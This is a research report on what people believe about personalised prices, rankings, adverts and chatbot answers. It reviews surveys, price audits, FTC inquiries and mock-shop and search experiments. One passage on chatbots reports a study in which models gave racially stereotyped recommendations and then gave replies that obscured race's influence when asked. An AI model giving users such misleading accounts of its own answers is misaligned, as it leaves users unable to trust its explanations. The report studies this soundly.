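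Respondents could rate several explanations as likely, and many evidently did, so the headline figures include many people who thought listening was one possibility among others. In all three countries, respondents on average rated their own earlier searches and purchases as a more likely explanation than listening. People who had often noticed such adverts were more inclined to believe in listening, as were people who generally tended to believe in conspiracies. Skill with technology made no detectable difference to this belief.

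The belief that companies use audio to target adverts may be hard to change. In a survey of 35 people, Abu Dayeh, Al Attiyah and colleagues found that 63% held it (*More Than Just Data*, 2025). Technical and legal explanations had only a limited effect, and people who distrusted voice assistants were especially likely to keep the belief. The sample is too small for the 63% to mean much on its own, but it is close to what Segijn and colleagues found.

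Someone who thinks her phone is listening knows that advertisers are targeting her, so she doesn't assume that everyone sees the same adverts. Her likely mistake is about where the advertisers got their data. She could still act on that mistake, for example by turning off the microphone but letting advertisers track her browsing, or by avoiding certain subjects when her phone is nearby.

### Why the answers are hard to interpret

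People who say they know about personalisation may not notice it when they meet it, as the Commission's experiment showed. They may also get the idea of personalisation from the questionnaire. In the Commission's survey, more people thought that most websites targeted adverts than claimed any understanding of targeted advertising, so at least a few judged how common the practice was without claiming to understand it.

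Segijn and colleagues' results suggest that prompting can strongly affect answers. Before listing any explanations, they asked respondents to explain the adverts in their own words. Among those who had noticed an advert that matched a conversation, 47% of Americans, 20% of Dutch people and 28% of Poles mentioned listening. These figures are far below the later ones, even though they cover the people most inclined to believe in listening. Part of the gap exists because the researchers did not count the many stories that hinted at listening without mentioning it. The open question also followed an introduction about adverts that match conversations, so no answer was entirely unprompted.

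Avoiding prompts brings a different problem. Eiband, Völkel and colleagues (2020), in *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications*, point out that many people don't use words such as "algorithm", so asking them directly about their experience with one is unlikely to reveal much. They instead studied 45,448 app reviews and turned the complaints they found into short scenarios for a later survey. The question about Sarah's post similarly describes a situation that any Facebook user would recognise, without technical terms.

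People can also pass a test of knowledge because they are suspicious rather than informed. Segijn and colleagues had planned to measure awareness of algorithms with four true-or-false statements, including one that websites can collect data about visitors who haven't registered. They dropped the measure because it could not separate people who understood the practices from people who merely suspected them. Suppose 30 people in 100 understand tracking and another 40 suspect companies of everything. If every statement in a test describes a real practice, all 70 will pass. Adding a false statement that sounds sinister would help to tell the two groups apart, because only the 40 would agree with it.

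None of the figures above gives the share of people who look at a particular price or ranking and assume that others see the same. A pollster could show people a real product page and ask what another customer would see at that moment, but the question itself might make them suspicious. Paying people for correctly guessing the price another shopper saw would be less leading, but a person who thinks prices vary might still guess her own price because she has no better guess. The pollster would therefore also have to ask how sure she was. An answer of 95% would indicate the uniformity belief, while 40% would indicate only a best guess. The answers would probably also differ between products, since the same shopper may be certain that others see the same price for a carton of milk but no longer assume this about a flight.

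## What mystery shoppers and audits find

Companies can check their own records to see what they personalise, but outsiders have to compare what different visitors see. These comparisons suggest that online shops often change the order of products from one visitor to another but seldom change the price, although tests of two popular apps found much larger price differences.

### How a matched comparison works

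Suppose researchers want to know whether a hotel booking site charges people more when they use a phone. They have two people look up the same room and date at the same moment, one on a phone and one on a laptop. The timing matters because the site may raise the price for everyone when another room sells. Both people connect from the same place, reach the site by the same route and use a browser with no stored history. The researchers repeat the comparison with other hotels and on other days. They then test the effects of the browser, the visitor's past searches and the route to the site, changing one at a time.

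Two identical visits can also produce different pages, perhaps because the site is running a random test or because its servers update at slightly different times. The researchers therefore add a control pair of simultaneous visits with the same device and settings. If the phone and laptop pages differ in 30 comparisons out of 100 and the control pages differ in 25, only the extra five are evidence that the device matters, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

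Mystery shoppers and auditors check which items appear, in what order and at what price. They can compare prices only for the same item, because price steering can give one visitor a page with a higher average price than another's, even if each item costs both visitors the same.

The visitors can be real people or sock puppets. Real customers have the accounts and purchase histories that a company would use, but they differ from one another in so many ways that researchers struggle to tell which difference affected the results. Researchers can make two sock puppets that differ in only one known way, but a few days of invented browsing may look nothing like a real customer's record.

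### The European Commission's exercise

For its 2018 market study, the European Commission had mystery shoppers look for televisions, sports shoes, hotel rooms and airline tickets at 160 online shops in the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The ticket sites were booking platforms, not the airlines' own websites. The study compared visits in which the shop could observe something about the shopper, such as past online behaviour, a mobile device, a different browser, or arrival through a search engine or price comparison site, with baseline visits in which it could not.

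| Product | Share of sites that changed the ranking | Number of sites with a price difference |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 92% | 19 |
| Hotel rooms | 76% | 9 |
| Sports shoes | 41% | 4 |
| Televisions | 36% | 2 |
| All four | 61% | 34 |

The share of sites that changed which five products they listed, or their order, ranged from 42% in Germany to 79% in Poland. Rankings changed most when shoppers arrived through a price comparison site or used a mobile device.

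The Commission called all of this personalised ranking, including differences that depended only on the device or how the shopper reached the site. A shop that shows one list to every phone user and another to every laptop user would count, although anyone who switched devices would see both lists. The share of sites that ranked products by an individual's history could therefore be well below 61%. Even so, a shopper on a phone would often have been wrong to assume that a friend on a laptop saw the same list.

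Prices varied much less. When shoppers saw identical products, the price differed from the baseline in only 6% of cases, and the median difference was below 1.6%, or less than €8 on a €500 television. Shoppers whom the site could observe did not consistently see higher or lower prices than other shoppers. On this evidence, the 28% of survey respondents who thought that most websites personalised prices overestimated how common the practice was.

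Some of the 34 sites with a price difference may not have been personalising. Most of them sold travel, where prices change often for everyone, and the Commission warned that sellers use pricing algorithms both for dynamic pricing and for charging different people different amounts. Ordinary price changes between visits would produce roughly the same small differences in no consistent direction. The effect most likely to be real involved visitors from price comparison sites, who in some countries saw prices that differed by up to 3% on average from those shown to people who came directly or through a search engine. A shop has a reason to treat these visitors differently even if it knows nothing else about them, because they have just seen its competitors' prices.

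The Commission also checked for steering. Where a site put different products at the top for different shoppers, those products were not systematically more or less expensive in any of the four markets, though prices differed slightly within some product categories. The comparison did not account for quality, so it could have missed a shop that moved worse products up the list at the same price.

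In 65% of the visits in which shoppers believed they had seen a targeted advert, they could find no information about why they were seeing it. They saw a notice near the advert identifying it as personalised in only 9% of these visits. The shoppers had to judge for themselves which adverts were targeted, and the Commission accepted that they may have missed subtler notices.

The exercise took place before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applied, so notices may be more common now. The Commission also cautioned that its 160 sites might not represent European online trade as a whole, and that companies' tailoring methods were developing quickly and hard to detect.

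### Other price audits

Earlier audits had found more tailoring in some places. *Detecting Price and Search Discrimination on the Internet* (Mikians et al., 2012) found prices that varied with a visitor's location and the site they came from. It also found that browsers trained to look like those of affluent shoppers were sometimes shown more expensive products than those trained to look thrifty. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak et al., 2014) compared what 300 real users saw with control searches on 16 shopping and travel sites. It found differences in prices or rankings on nine sites, including lower hotel prices for signed-in members, different results for phone users, and what appeared to be random tests.

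Britain's Office of Fair Trading (OFT) began its own investigation in November 2012. The DMA, a marketing trade body, reports in *OFT finds no evidence of personalised pricing hikes online* that the OFT concluded online retailers were using customers' data to offer personalised discounts but not to raise prices. But selective discounts are a form of personalised pricing.

Two German studies also found little evidence of personalised pricing. Researchers working for the country's justice and consumer protection ministry tracked prices at leading online shops and platforms for three months, varying the device, operating system, browser, privacy settings, location, browsing history and social media use. *German study finds no evidence of personalised pricing* (2021) reports that some hotel prices differed between desktop and mobile devices, but the statistical analysis did not confirm personalised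 pricing. Most of the price differences were marginal, and they were typically targeted discounts.

*Personalised Pricing in German E-Commerce*, by the regional consumer association Verbraucherzentrale Brandenburg, covers 16 retailers, Amazon and the independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace. The association found no personalised pricing at the great majority of the retailers. Two set prices by location, and prices on Amazon and its marketplace differed by device. Pricing by location is an ambiguous sign of personalisation, since a shop may charge more in one region because delivery costs more or it has fewer competitors there.

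In tests of the dating app Tinder, about 100 people in each of six countries entered their name, age, gender and sexual preference, then reported the monthly price of the paid version, according to Euroconsumers. In one country they reported 31 different prices. Consumers International's *Consumers worldwide concerned by opaque online pricing* reports that, across the study, some users faced prices up to five times as high as others for the same service.

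These participants were real people who differed in many ways at once, so the range of prices does not show which characteristics affected the price or how much of the variation was random. But personalised pricing is more likely in an app of this kind than in a shop selling televisions. Users must describe themselves before they see a price, and they cannot look up the same subscription at a rival or buy it second-hand from someone who paid less.

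### The Instacart test

The Instacart test that found five prices for a dozen eggs also found large differences, and participants' locations probably did not cause them. In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative and its partners ran five sessions covering two Target and three Safeway stores. In each session, participants added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets. Four sessions took place by video call. In the fifth, participants sat together in a conference room about a mile from the store, and their prices varied in the same way as those of people at home.

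Among items with more than one price, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest. Basket totals varied less, by about 7%, partly because people who saw a high price for one item could see a low price for another. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries came to $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. Participants fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every item, with as few as four groups at some stores and seven at a Target in Saint Paul. This suggests that software had assigned each shopper to a group, but it could have done so at random or by income, for example.

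The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and participants' characteristics, which suggests that prices were assigned at random. The evidence is weaker for past use of Instacart, because the researchers had collected shopping histories only in the Target sessions. They also could not test for links to anything missing from their questionnaire, such as how long someone had looked at a product, so the public has to rely on the company's statements about those characteristics.

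The Target tests were Instacart's idea, meant to work out how much to add to the retailer's prices. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart, which then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added an amount to cover its own costs.

The researchers also found tailoring in the crossed-out "original" prices, which a comparison of final prices would have missed. Everyone at one Washington Safeway saw a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but its "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Some shoppers therefore thought they were getting a better bargain than others who paid the same.

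Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price variation could cost a family of four $1,200 a year, about 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it were always in a group charged higher prices and the comparison family were always in a group charged lower ones. If Instacart reassigned customers at random for each test, much of the difference would cancel out over a year.

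In a follow-up that November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar tests at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. When Instacart ended its item price tests in December, it conceded that they had left some customers "questioning the prices they see". Retailers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, so two shoppers may still pay different amounts for the same item, even if the listed price is now the same.

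That same month, Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle FTC claims unrelated to the price tests. The FTC claimed that Instacart had advertised free delivery and then charged for it, and had enrolled people in a paid subscription after a free trial without telling them clearly.

### Search engines

Search results are harder to compare than prices, which have a common unit, and the same figures can support opposite conclusions. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that promotes itself on privacy, asked 87 people in the United States to run the same Google searches, once signed in and once signed out in a private window. Most saw at least one result that no other participant saw, according to ITPro's *Google still personalising search results after years of denial, says DuckDuckGo study*. When they searched for "immigration", the most common item in the news box appeared for only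 46% of them.

DuckDuckGo concluded that Google was tailoring search results even for people who had signed out. Google called the method flawed and said its search engine used location and time but did not personalise results with the information Google held about users.

The study's comparison of windows gives some support to Google. Results differed more than twice as much between two people's private windows as between one person's private and ordinary windows. If Google had relied heavily on account histories, signing out should have changed each person's results a good deal. Participants must have differed in some other way, such as their location or the Google server that answered them. Google might also have recognised their devices after they signed out. Researchers could test this with new computers in different towns. If the computers' results varied as much as the participants'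 did, personal history would not be needed to explain the variation.

Signing in likewise made little difference to search results in Juneja and colleagues' YouTube audit. Both studies suggest that someone who opens a private window to find out what other people see will probably get much the same search results as before. She may conclude that everyone does, although a stranger's results could differ far more from hers.

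### Chatbots

Chatbots' answers are partly random, so researchers need to know how much the answers would vary without any personal data. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 set questions and copied the answers into a survey. Nine questions each asked for five recommendations, on subjects such as films, restaurants and credit cards. The other four came from standard tests of knowledge and moral judgement.

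The researchers also put the questions repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the programming interface for developers, which carries no stored information about a user. These answers varied much less than those given to real users. When the question was which companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers without an account and 35% of answers to real users. If answers are independent, two people chosen at random would both have seen Tesla 86% of the time at the first rate and 12% at the second. A user who assumed that everyone else got the same list would usually have been wrong.

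It is less clear that stored data about users caused the difference. A chatbot's website may give the model hidden instructions, the user's location or other material that the programming interface leaves out. Restaurant suggestions, for example, would vary between people in different cities. Participants were told to start afresh each time, but four of the 32 conversations that the researchers could check through working links contained earlier messages. To isolate the effect of stored data, each participant would have to ask the same question several times with the chatbot's memory on and several times with it off.

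The sample may also have exaggerated the variation. The researchers asked ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on. Half of those who started the survey dropped out, some because they did not want to create or log in to an account. Those who stayed may therefore have had more stored information than the average user.

Simulated users provide better evidence that personal information can change an answer. Wang and colleagues gave the models invented profiles, such as a village mayor or a retired person with eight grandchildren, and asked the same questions through the same programming interface. The recommendations varied more than those given without a profile, and tended to vary even more than real users' did. The profile was the only addition, so it probably caused the extra variation. When the simulations used other people's past conversations instead of profiles, the recommendations varied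 less than real users' did. Invented profiles may therefore overstate how much tailoring people get, while borrowed conversations may understate it.

Other studies have examined whether chatbots tailor answers to an identity that the user never meant to provide. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar et al., 2025) found that when users asked for suggestions, models' responses reflected strong assumptions about the users' culture based on their names alone. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban et al., 2024) tested whether models' replies would disclose such tailoring. Simulated users revealed their race either directly or through indirect cues. The models gave racially stereotyped recommendations in both cases, and when asked about this, they gave replies that obscured the influence of race.

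Such a reply misinforms the user, but it need not be a deliberate lie, because a model that explains its answer generates a plausible account and may have no access to what shaped the answer. Companies have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the exact rates may no longer hold. But asking the chatbot still cannot settle whether an answer was tailored.

### What outsiders cannot see

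An audit records the page a company delivers, but not the data used to produce it. A grocer might base discounts on five years of loyalty card purchases, which a new account won't have. An audit that finds nothing is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a shop raises prices for 2% of its customers, and researchers test it with 20 accounts that resemble its customers in every way. The researchers have only a 33% chance of seeing a raised price. If the shop selects those customers by their past purchases and the test accounts have none, the chance is zero.

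An audit also cannot establish why two pages differ. A higher price shown on a phone may mean that the company thinks phone users will pay more, or that a discount on its website has not yet reached its app. Amazon and Instacart both described differences as random, but companies have their own reasons for saying so. The House Oversight Committee (2026) opened an inquiry into surveillance pricing in March, and has since told the FTC that consumers often cannot tell whether or how their data affects the price they pay.

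Audits also don't measure how people respond to what they see on the page. Participants in the Instacart test stopped before paying, so their screenshots don't show whether a higher egg price would have sent them to another shop. Outsiders would need sales records or their own experiment to learn that.

### What companies have to reveal to the FTC

The FTC can order companies to hand over such information without accusing them of breaking the law. In July 2024, it sent orders to eight firms that supply other businesses with pricing tools and advice. Its staff published early findings in January 2025, using documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey.

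FTC staff (2025) described software that recommends prices, sorts customers into segments or reorders the products they see. Some tools set prices for a whole group of stores, while others could use individuals' browsing and purchases to decide who gets a discount. The inputs could include mouse movements and products left in an online basket. In one example, a pharmacy withholds a discount on non-prescription medicines from regular customers, because it expects them to buy anyway, and sends it to customers it seems to be losing. Researchers using new accounts would be unlikely to discover this, because none of their accounts would belong to a regular customer.

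The pharmacy and all the other examples the staff published are hypothetical, because the FTC had to protect the firms' trade secrets. The FTC reported that the firms worked with at least 250 clients, but not all of these clients necessarily personalise prices, since the firms also sell general pricing tools. Some of the firms disputed that their products set individual prices. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said that retailers "frequently use" personal information to set prices, a stronger claim than the published examples can support.

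Ferguson (2025) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the agency had published "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings" while staff were still gathering documents. He soon replaced Khan as chair and closed the study, leaving the documents already collected largely unpublished. They would probably have shown more about the tools' capabilities than about how shops used them.

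The orders of 28 October 2026 go to companies that deal directly with customers. The FTC (2026) described the recipients as airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms, but the list also includes two large retailers. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, names the nine companies as JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. They must explain whether prices vary from person to person because of loyalty schemes or the analysis of personal data. Those that use gig workers must also explain how they set individual workers' pay. The agency said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the earlier study, because it had questioned only middlemen.

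The companies have 45 days to reply, until about 12 December. Their answers could show whether a given price difference came from personal data, a random test or a change in demand. Companies that have run their own experiments may also know how customers responded to different prices, but sales records don't show what those customers thought other people were paying. Much of the detail may never become public, because the FTC must combine or anonymise the information where necessary to protect trade secrets. Travellers could therefore learn that some airlines personalise fares without learning which ones.

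## Experiments on hidden personalisation in shopping

Researchers can study what buyers believed as well as what they bought by building their own shop. They can then control what participants see, decide how much to tell them, and ask afterwards what they noticed. The European Commission commissioned such an experiment for its 2018 market study. Participants chose certain products more often when the shop personalised them, and most failed to recognise the personalisation. However, the personalised products also had the best positions on the page and, for some participants, lower prices, so the headline figures aren't enough to conclude that participants chose them because nobody had told them about the personalisation.

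### The Commission's mock shop

The Commission's contractors ran the experiment in mid-2017, in the eight countries where they also did the mystery shopping. Participants visited an imitation search platform and had to choose one of eight products to buy. According to the European Commission, the researchers first showed participants information about their "previous, similar searches". This search history seems to have been made up for the experiment.

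The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the platform. In the baseline version, the eight products appeared in random order. Some participants instead saw a list ordered by their search history or browser. Others saw higher or lower prices for the same product depending on their search history. Another group saw a targeted advert together with a list in random or personalised order.

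The researchers also varied how much they told participants about the personalisation. One group received no explanation, a second saw a prominent notice, and a third saw the notice and a button that let them clear their cookies and search again in one click. A notice on the purchase page described some results as "recommended so as to provide you with the most relevant products". Another, under certain products in the search results, read "based on your previous purchases/history".

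In three of the versions, personalisation affected how many participants chose a personalised product when they saw no notice. The Commission gives figures for two of these three versions.

| Version, without a notice | Advantages of the personalised products | Share choosing one |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | None, since the order was random | 50% |
| Targeted advert and personalised ranking | An advert and a place in the top three | 62% |
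| Lowered prices | A lower price and a place in the top three | 66% |

Few participants noticed the personalisation. Of those who saw lowered prices, fewer than 20% correctly identified them as personalised. Personalised ranking was a little easier to spot, and 29% recognised it without a notice and about 40% with one. Notices made very little difference to whether people recognised personalised prices or targeted adverts.

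About six in ten participants missed the personalised ranking even when a notice mentioned it. They had just read about their supposed search history, which should have made them more alert than ordinary shoppers.

The 29% may overstate how many people noticed the personalisation, because people who suspect every shop of personalising would give the right answer without spotting anything. If 25 in 100 people would call even a random list personalised, only about four of the 29 in 100 who answered correctly were responding to something on the page.

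The wording of the notices may explain why they had so little effect in the case of prices. Participants learned that their results reflected earlier searches or purchases, which accounts for the products shown but not for their prices.

### Position, price and fit

The 66% and 50% figures come from two different lists, neither of which had a notice, so the 16-point gap between them can't isolate the effect of concealment. Concealment could explain none of the gap, if 66% of people would still have chosen a personalised product after learning about the personalisation, or all of it, if learning about it would have brought the share down to 50%.

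Position probably explains part of the gap, and the price cut may have added less than one would expect. In the version with an advert and a personalised ranking but no discount, 62% chose a personalised product, four percentage points fewer than in the version with lowered prices. The comparison is rough because the advert may also have attracted buyers.

The baseline figure of 50% also needs explaining. If three of the eight products counted as personalised, people choosing at random would have picked one of them 37.5% of the time. Participants may have favoured these products because they matched the search history in the task, perhaps thinking that they were supposed to choose a match. In that case, the baseline already includes some of the effect of fit. If the researchers instead counted whichever products were in the top three places, the extra 12.5 points could be an effect of position.

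For the UK government's *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, researchers randomly divided 8,009 people into eight groups and sent them to a mock headphone shop with 432 products. They first asked people what they wanted and how much they would pay, then used the answers to order the products differently for different groups. Knowing these preferences in advance, they could check whether an order led people to headphones that suited them or simply to those at the top. But a trial that changes only the order can't show whether people would have chosen differently had they known how the shop ranked the products.

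Fewer than 20 in 100 participants recognised the lowered prices as personalised, but 66 in 100 chose a personalised product. At least 46 in 100, most of those buyers, must therefore have chosen one without recognising the pricing. This assumes that the recognition figure holds for people who saw no notice, which is reasonable given how little the notices changed it. A further difficulty is that someone who learns she has been getting a discount that others lack has good reason to take it.

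A hidden price increase is the more worrying case. Some participants in the Commission's experiment saw raised prices, but neither headline figure comes from that group. Comparing those in the group who got an effective notice with those who didn't would be a much better test of whether concealment costs buyers money.

London Economics (2018), one of the contractors, concluded more cautiously that consumers may be more likely to buy personalised products when websites target both adverts and offers to them. It attributed the result to the targeting and made no claim about secrecy.

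The Commission also cites an industry figure that behaviourally targeted advertising makes visitors more than five times as likely to complete a purchase (3.8%, against an average of 0.7% for untargeted advertising). This is even weaker evidence, because advertisers aim targeted adverts at people who have already shown an interest. If 3.5% of people who recently looked at a pair of boots would buy them without any advert, and 3.8% buy them after seeing one, the advert has added only 0.3 percentage points. Even that gain may not depend on people being unaware of the targeting.

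### What the notices changed

The Commission's notices come closer to a test of concealment, because participants with and without them used the same versions of the platform. The Commission found that the notices usually made no significant difference to whether people bought anything, but they may still have changed what people bought. Suppose 80 people in 100 buy something with or without a notice, but 50 of them choose a personalised product without it and only 40 with it. The notice has then led ten people to choose differently without changing the total number of purchases. Detecting such a change would require comparing the share of people who chose a personalised product at each level of openness, with the list and prices unchanged.

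Participants could also switch to another platform when confirming the purchase. Fewer switched when they had both the notice and the one-click button (26.3%) than when they had no notice (33.6%), according to figures from the Commission's full report cited in Ennis and Lam's review for the UK government. If secrecy keeps customers from leaving, more of them should have switched after seeing a notice.

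One explanation is that people trusted a platform more when it was open with them. Another is that the button let them respond without leaving, since they could clear their cookies and search again on the same site. The 26.3% figure reflects the openness and the button together, so we can't tell from it which mattered. Total purchases usually didn't differ significantly, even though fewer departures should mean more purchases. Some people who stayed may have given up on buying, or the fall in switching may have come mainly from a few versions of the platform.

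The researchers also asked participants what they would do in real life. 39% said they would go ahead with the purchase when there was no notice, and 41% when there was one. Between 43% and 46% of those who would not go ahead said one reason was that they might pay more than usual. In the versions with personalised prices, about 44% objected to the use of their data to build a profile, which is unrelated to what other customers see. Ennis and Lam add that surveys of this kind often show the correct direction of an effect but exaggerate its size, because people don't always do what they say they will.

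The notices gave so few people new knowledge that these small differences don't rule out an effect of knowing. They raised recognition of personalised ranking by about 11 percentage points. If recognising it made a person 20 points less likely to choose a personalised product, which would be a large effect, the notice would reduce the share choosing one by only 2.2 points, because only 11 people in 100 would learn of the ranking from it. Researchers would need nearly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a drop. For prices, the notices barely changed recognition, so even a huge sample would reveal little about the effect of knowing.

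A notice can also make a product more attractive. Shops label products "recommended" because customers like recommendations, and a promise of "the most relevant products" sounds more like praise than a warning. Some participants may have learned that the ranking was personalised and become keener on the products at the top. If others became warier, the two reactions would partly cancel out. A plain statement that other customers see a different list would avoid much of this problem.

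The invented search history probably weakened reactions too. A participant who learns that a mock shop has used a history the researchers gave her has much less reason to be upset than a real shopper, who may feel watched or cheated when she learns that a site has used her purchases.

Some groups learned more from the notices than others. Among participants over 65 who saw personalised prices, the share who said they were aware of personalisation rose from 28% without a notice to 44% with one, according to Ennis and Lam. These participants may have realised that something about the page was personalised without realising that it was the price, which would explain why their awareness rose even though notices barely helped people recognise personalised prices. The Commission also found large gains in awareness among people who were economically inactive, short of money or new to online shopping.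 Notices may therefore help most among people who are least aware of personalisation, though the gains in awareness don't show that these participants chose differently.

Ennis and Lam conclude that even prominent notices may have little effect on what people do in ordinary transactions. Similarly, the OECD's *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* reports a laboratory experiment that could not confirm a significant effect on purchases.

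### Judging whether a choice was a mistake

A rise in sales from 50% to 66% could mean that a shop helped people find what they wanted or that it pushed them into buying something else. The European Commission's next large study, *Behavioral Study of Unfair Commercial Practices in the Digital Environment* (2022), looked at practices where pushing is more likely. It covers manipulative personalisation and "dark patterns", designs that trick or pressure people into decisions that are often against their interests. Francisco Lupiáñez-Villanueva of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) led the research. UOC's *A rise in unfair online commercial practices in the European Union* reports that exposure to these practices led consumers to make choices they would not otherwise have made.

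The study's best-known finding is that its mystery shoppers found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. The European Commission lists the most common as hidden information, preselected options, nagging, difficult cancellation and forced registration. A shop can do all of these to every customer in the same way, so the figure does not measure personalisation. Someone who struggles to cancel a subscription and assumes that everyone else does too may well be right.

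Lupiáñez-Villanueva also worked on *Testing for Manipulation*, which reports an experiment designed to distinguish mistakes from preferences. Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues first established what participants preferred, then measured how far dark patterns led them to decisions inconsistent with those preferences. They planned the analysis in advance and recruited a representative sample of 7,430 people from six countries.

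The idea is easy to apply to a personalised shop. Suppose a shopper says that next-day delivery is worth £3 to her. She picks a kettle with next-day delivery from the top of a personalised list, although the same kettle with slower delivery is £6 cheaper further down. By her own valuation, she has paid £3 too much. People make some errors like this on any website, so researchers would compare the error rate on the personalised list with the rate on a neutral one. If the errors became less common when researchers added a clear notice that the list was personalised, that would be evidence that concealment had contributed to them.

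Bogliacino and colleagues' test detects bad decisions whatever their cause. If a shopper gave in to a countdown clock while knowing that every visitor sees it, her decision would still count as inconsistent, even though she had no false belief about what other people see.

Asking shoppers how well they chose is a poor substitute for this kind of test, because Poirier (2025) found that people helped by a recommendation system made better choices but tended to underestimate how good those choices were. In four further online experiments with 1,366 people, Poirier studied how greater transparency affects people's view of the help they receive. A notice could improve or damage that view without changing which product anyone buys.

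### Explaining the pricing without changing it

An experiment on personalised pricing comes closer to varying what people know separately from what they are offered. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) offered 1,207 Americans a $10 Walmart gift card in up to four rounds, starting at $7 for everyone. The algorithm raised a participant's next price by $1 after each purchase and lowered it by $1 after each refusal. One participant in ten, chosen at random, received the outcome of one of their rounds, so the decisions could have real consequences.

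Every participant knew that an algorithm set the prices and that these could vary between rounds and between people. Porat also told one group that their purchases could affect their later prices. The pricing rule was the same whether or not participants were told this.

The explanation gives buyers a reason to hold back. A buyer who values the card at $8 and sees a price of $7 gains $1 by buying, but the next price will then be $8, which leaves her nothing to gain. If she declines, the next price will be $6 and she can gain $2. Declining is better if there is another round and costs her $1 if there isn't. Participants learned that a round was their last only when they reached it, so Porat could compare people who had a reason to hold back with people who no longer did.

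| Share buying the card | Knew it was the last round | Expected more rounds, no explanation | Expected more rounds, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 45% | about 29% | 25% |
| Round 3 | 52% | 45% | 41% |

People were much less willing to buy in round 2 when they expected to play again, even if nobody had explained the rule. They had seen one price change by then, and some had evidently worked out the cause. Porat found that this reluctance was larger and statistically clearer among participants who had the explanation. But the purchase rates above differed by only about four percentage points in each round between people with and without the explanation. With around 170 people in the explanation group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

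In the first round, the explanation had no detectable effect. About 32% of those who got the explanation bought the card, and 31% of those who didn't. Porat concludes that people had to see a price change at least once before they learned to respond to the system. A one-off notice in a shop may have the same weakness, because a customer who reads that her purchases affect her prices has not yet seen them change.

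The explanation did not always benefit participants. At the end of the experiment, Porat asked them for the most they would pay for the card, using a method that gave them no reason to understate it. Some had turned down prices below that amount, and this too was more common among people who had the explanation. They gave up a worthwhile purchase in the hope of a lower price later. Two other groups had the explanation and could stop the algorithm from using a purchase decision. They tended to block the use of that decision after buying, which prevented a price rise, and to allow it after declining, which earned a price cut.

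Ordinary shoppers would find it harder to respond this well. Of the people who completed the experiment, Porat excluded the 24% who failed a comprehension test on the instructions. The rest played a game with one simple rule and saw the result of each decision within minutes. A shop's prices may depend on hundreds of things a customer did over several months, so even a customer who knows her behaviour matters may have no idea what to change.

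The experiment also does not test the uniformity belief, because even participants without the explanation knew that other people might see different prices. The groups differed in how much they knew about the reason for their own price. Porat acknowledges that the design does not represent markets where buyers have no idea that an algorithm sets the price. Adding a group who saw the same prices without any mention of algorithms or other people would help fill this gap. If those participants bought more often in the early rounds than people who knew only that prices could vary between buyers, the difference would show how much that knowledge matters.

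## Experiments on tailored search results, feeds and chatbot answers

Everyone in Porat's experiment knew that other people might see different prices. In experiments on search results, feeds and chatbots, participants usually aren't told that others might see something different, but researchers seldom find out what participants assumed. The researchers change what people see, or its order, then measure opinions and sometimes ask whether anything seemed odd. Only one of the experiments described here, on online reviews, varied something close to the uniformity belief, and the others neither varied nor measured it.

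### Biased search rankings

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on ranking in 2015. Epstein's *Americas Digital Shield* (2024), written testimony for a hearing in Texas, reprints their paper. In the first three experiments, participants in one American city said which of two Australian politicians, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, they would vote for. Few participants knew much about either politician. They then read about both on a mock search engine and chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but one group's results listed the pages favouring Gillard first, another's listed those favouring Abbott first, and a control group's alternated between the two.

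Epstein and Robertson's main measure is the percentage increase, after the search, in the number of people supporting the candidate their results favoured, with both biased groups combined. In the first experiment, Gillard's support rose from 8 to 22 people in the group whose results favoured her, and Abbott's rose from 23 to 24 in the group whose results favoured him. The total rose from 31 to 46, an increase of 48.4%.

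| Experiment | Participants | Increase in support for the favoured candidate | Showed no awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, one US city | 102 | 48.4% | 75% |
| Second, one US city | 102 | 63.3% | 85% |
| Third, one US city | 102 | 36.7% | 100% |
| Online, all US states | 2,100 | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| India, 2014 election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 99.5% |

In the second, third and online experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by placing a result for the other candidate near the top. Participants counted as aware of the bias only if they ticked a box to say that something about the rankings bothered them and then described the bias in a comment. Someone who noticed the bias but didn't mind it would have counted as unaware.

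Even participants who noticed that their list favoured one candidate may have held the uniformity belief, supposing that everyone else was getting the same slanted list. Noticing did not protect people in the online experiment, where support for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed the slant and by 36.3% among the 1,280 who didn't. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that a visible slant seemed to confirm which candidate was better. With only 120 people, though, the 45.0% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 58%, and those who noticed may simply have read more of the results.

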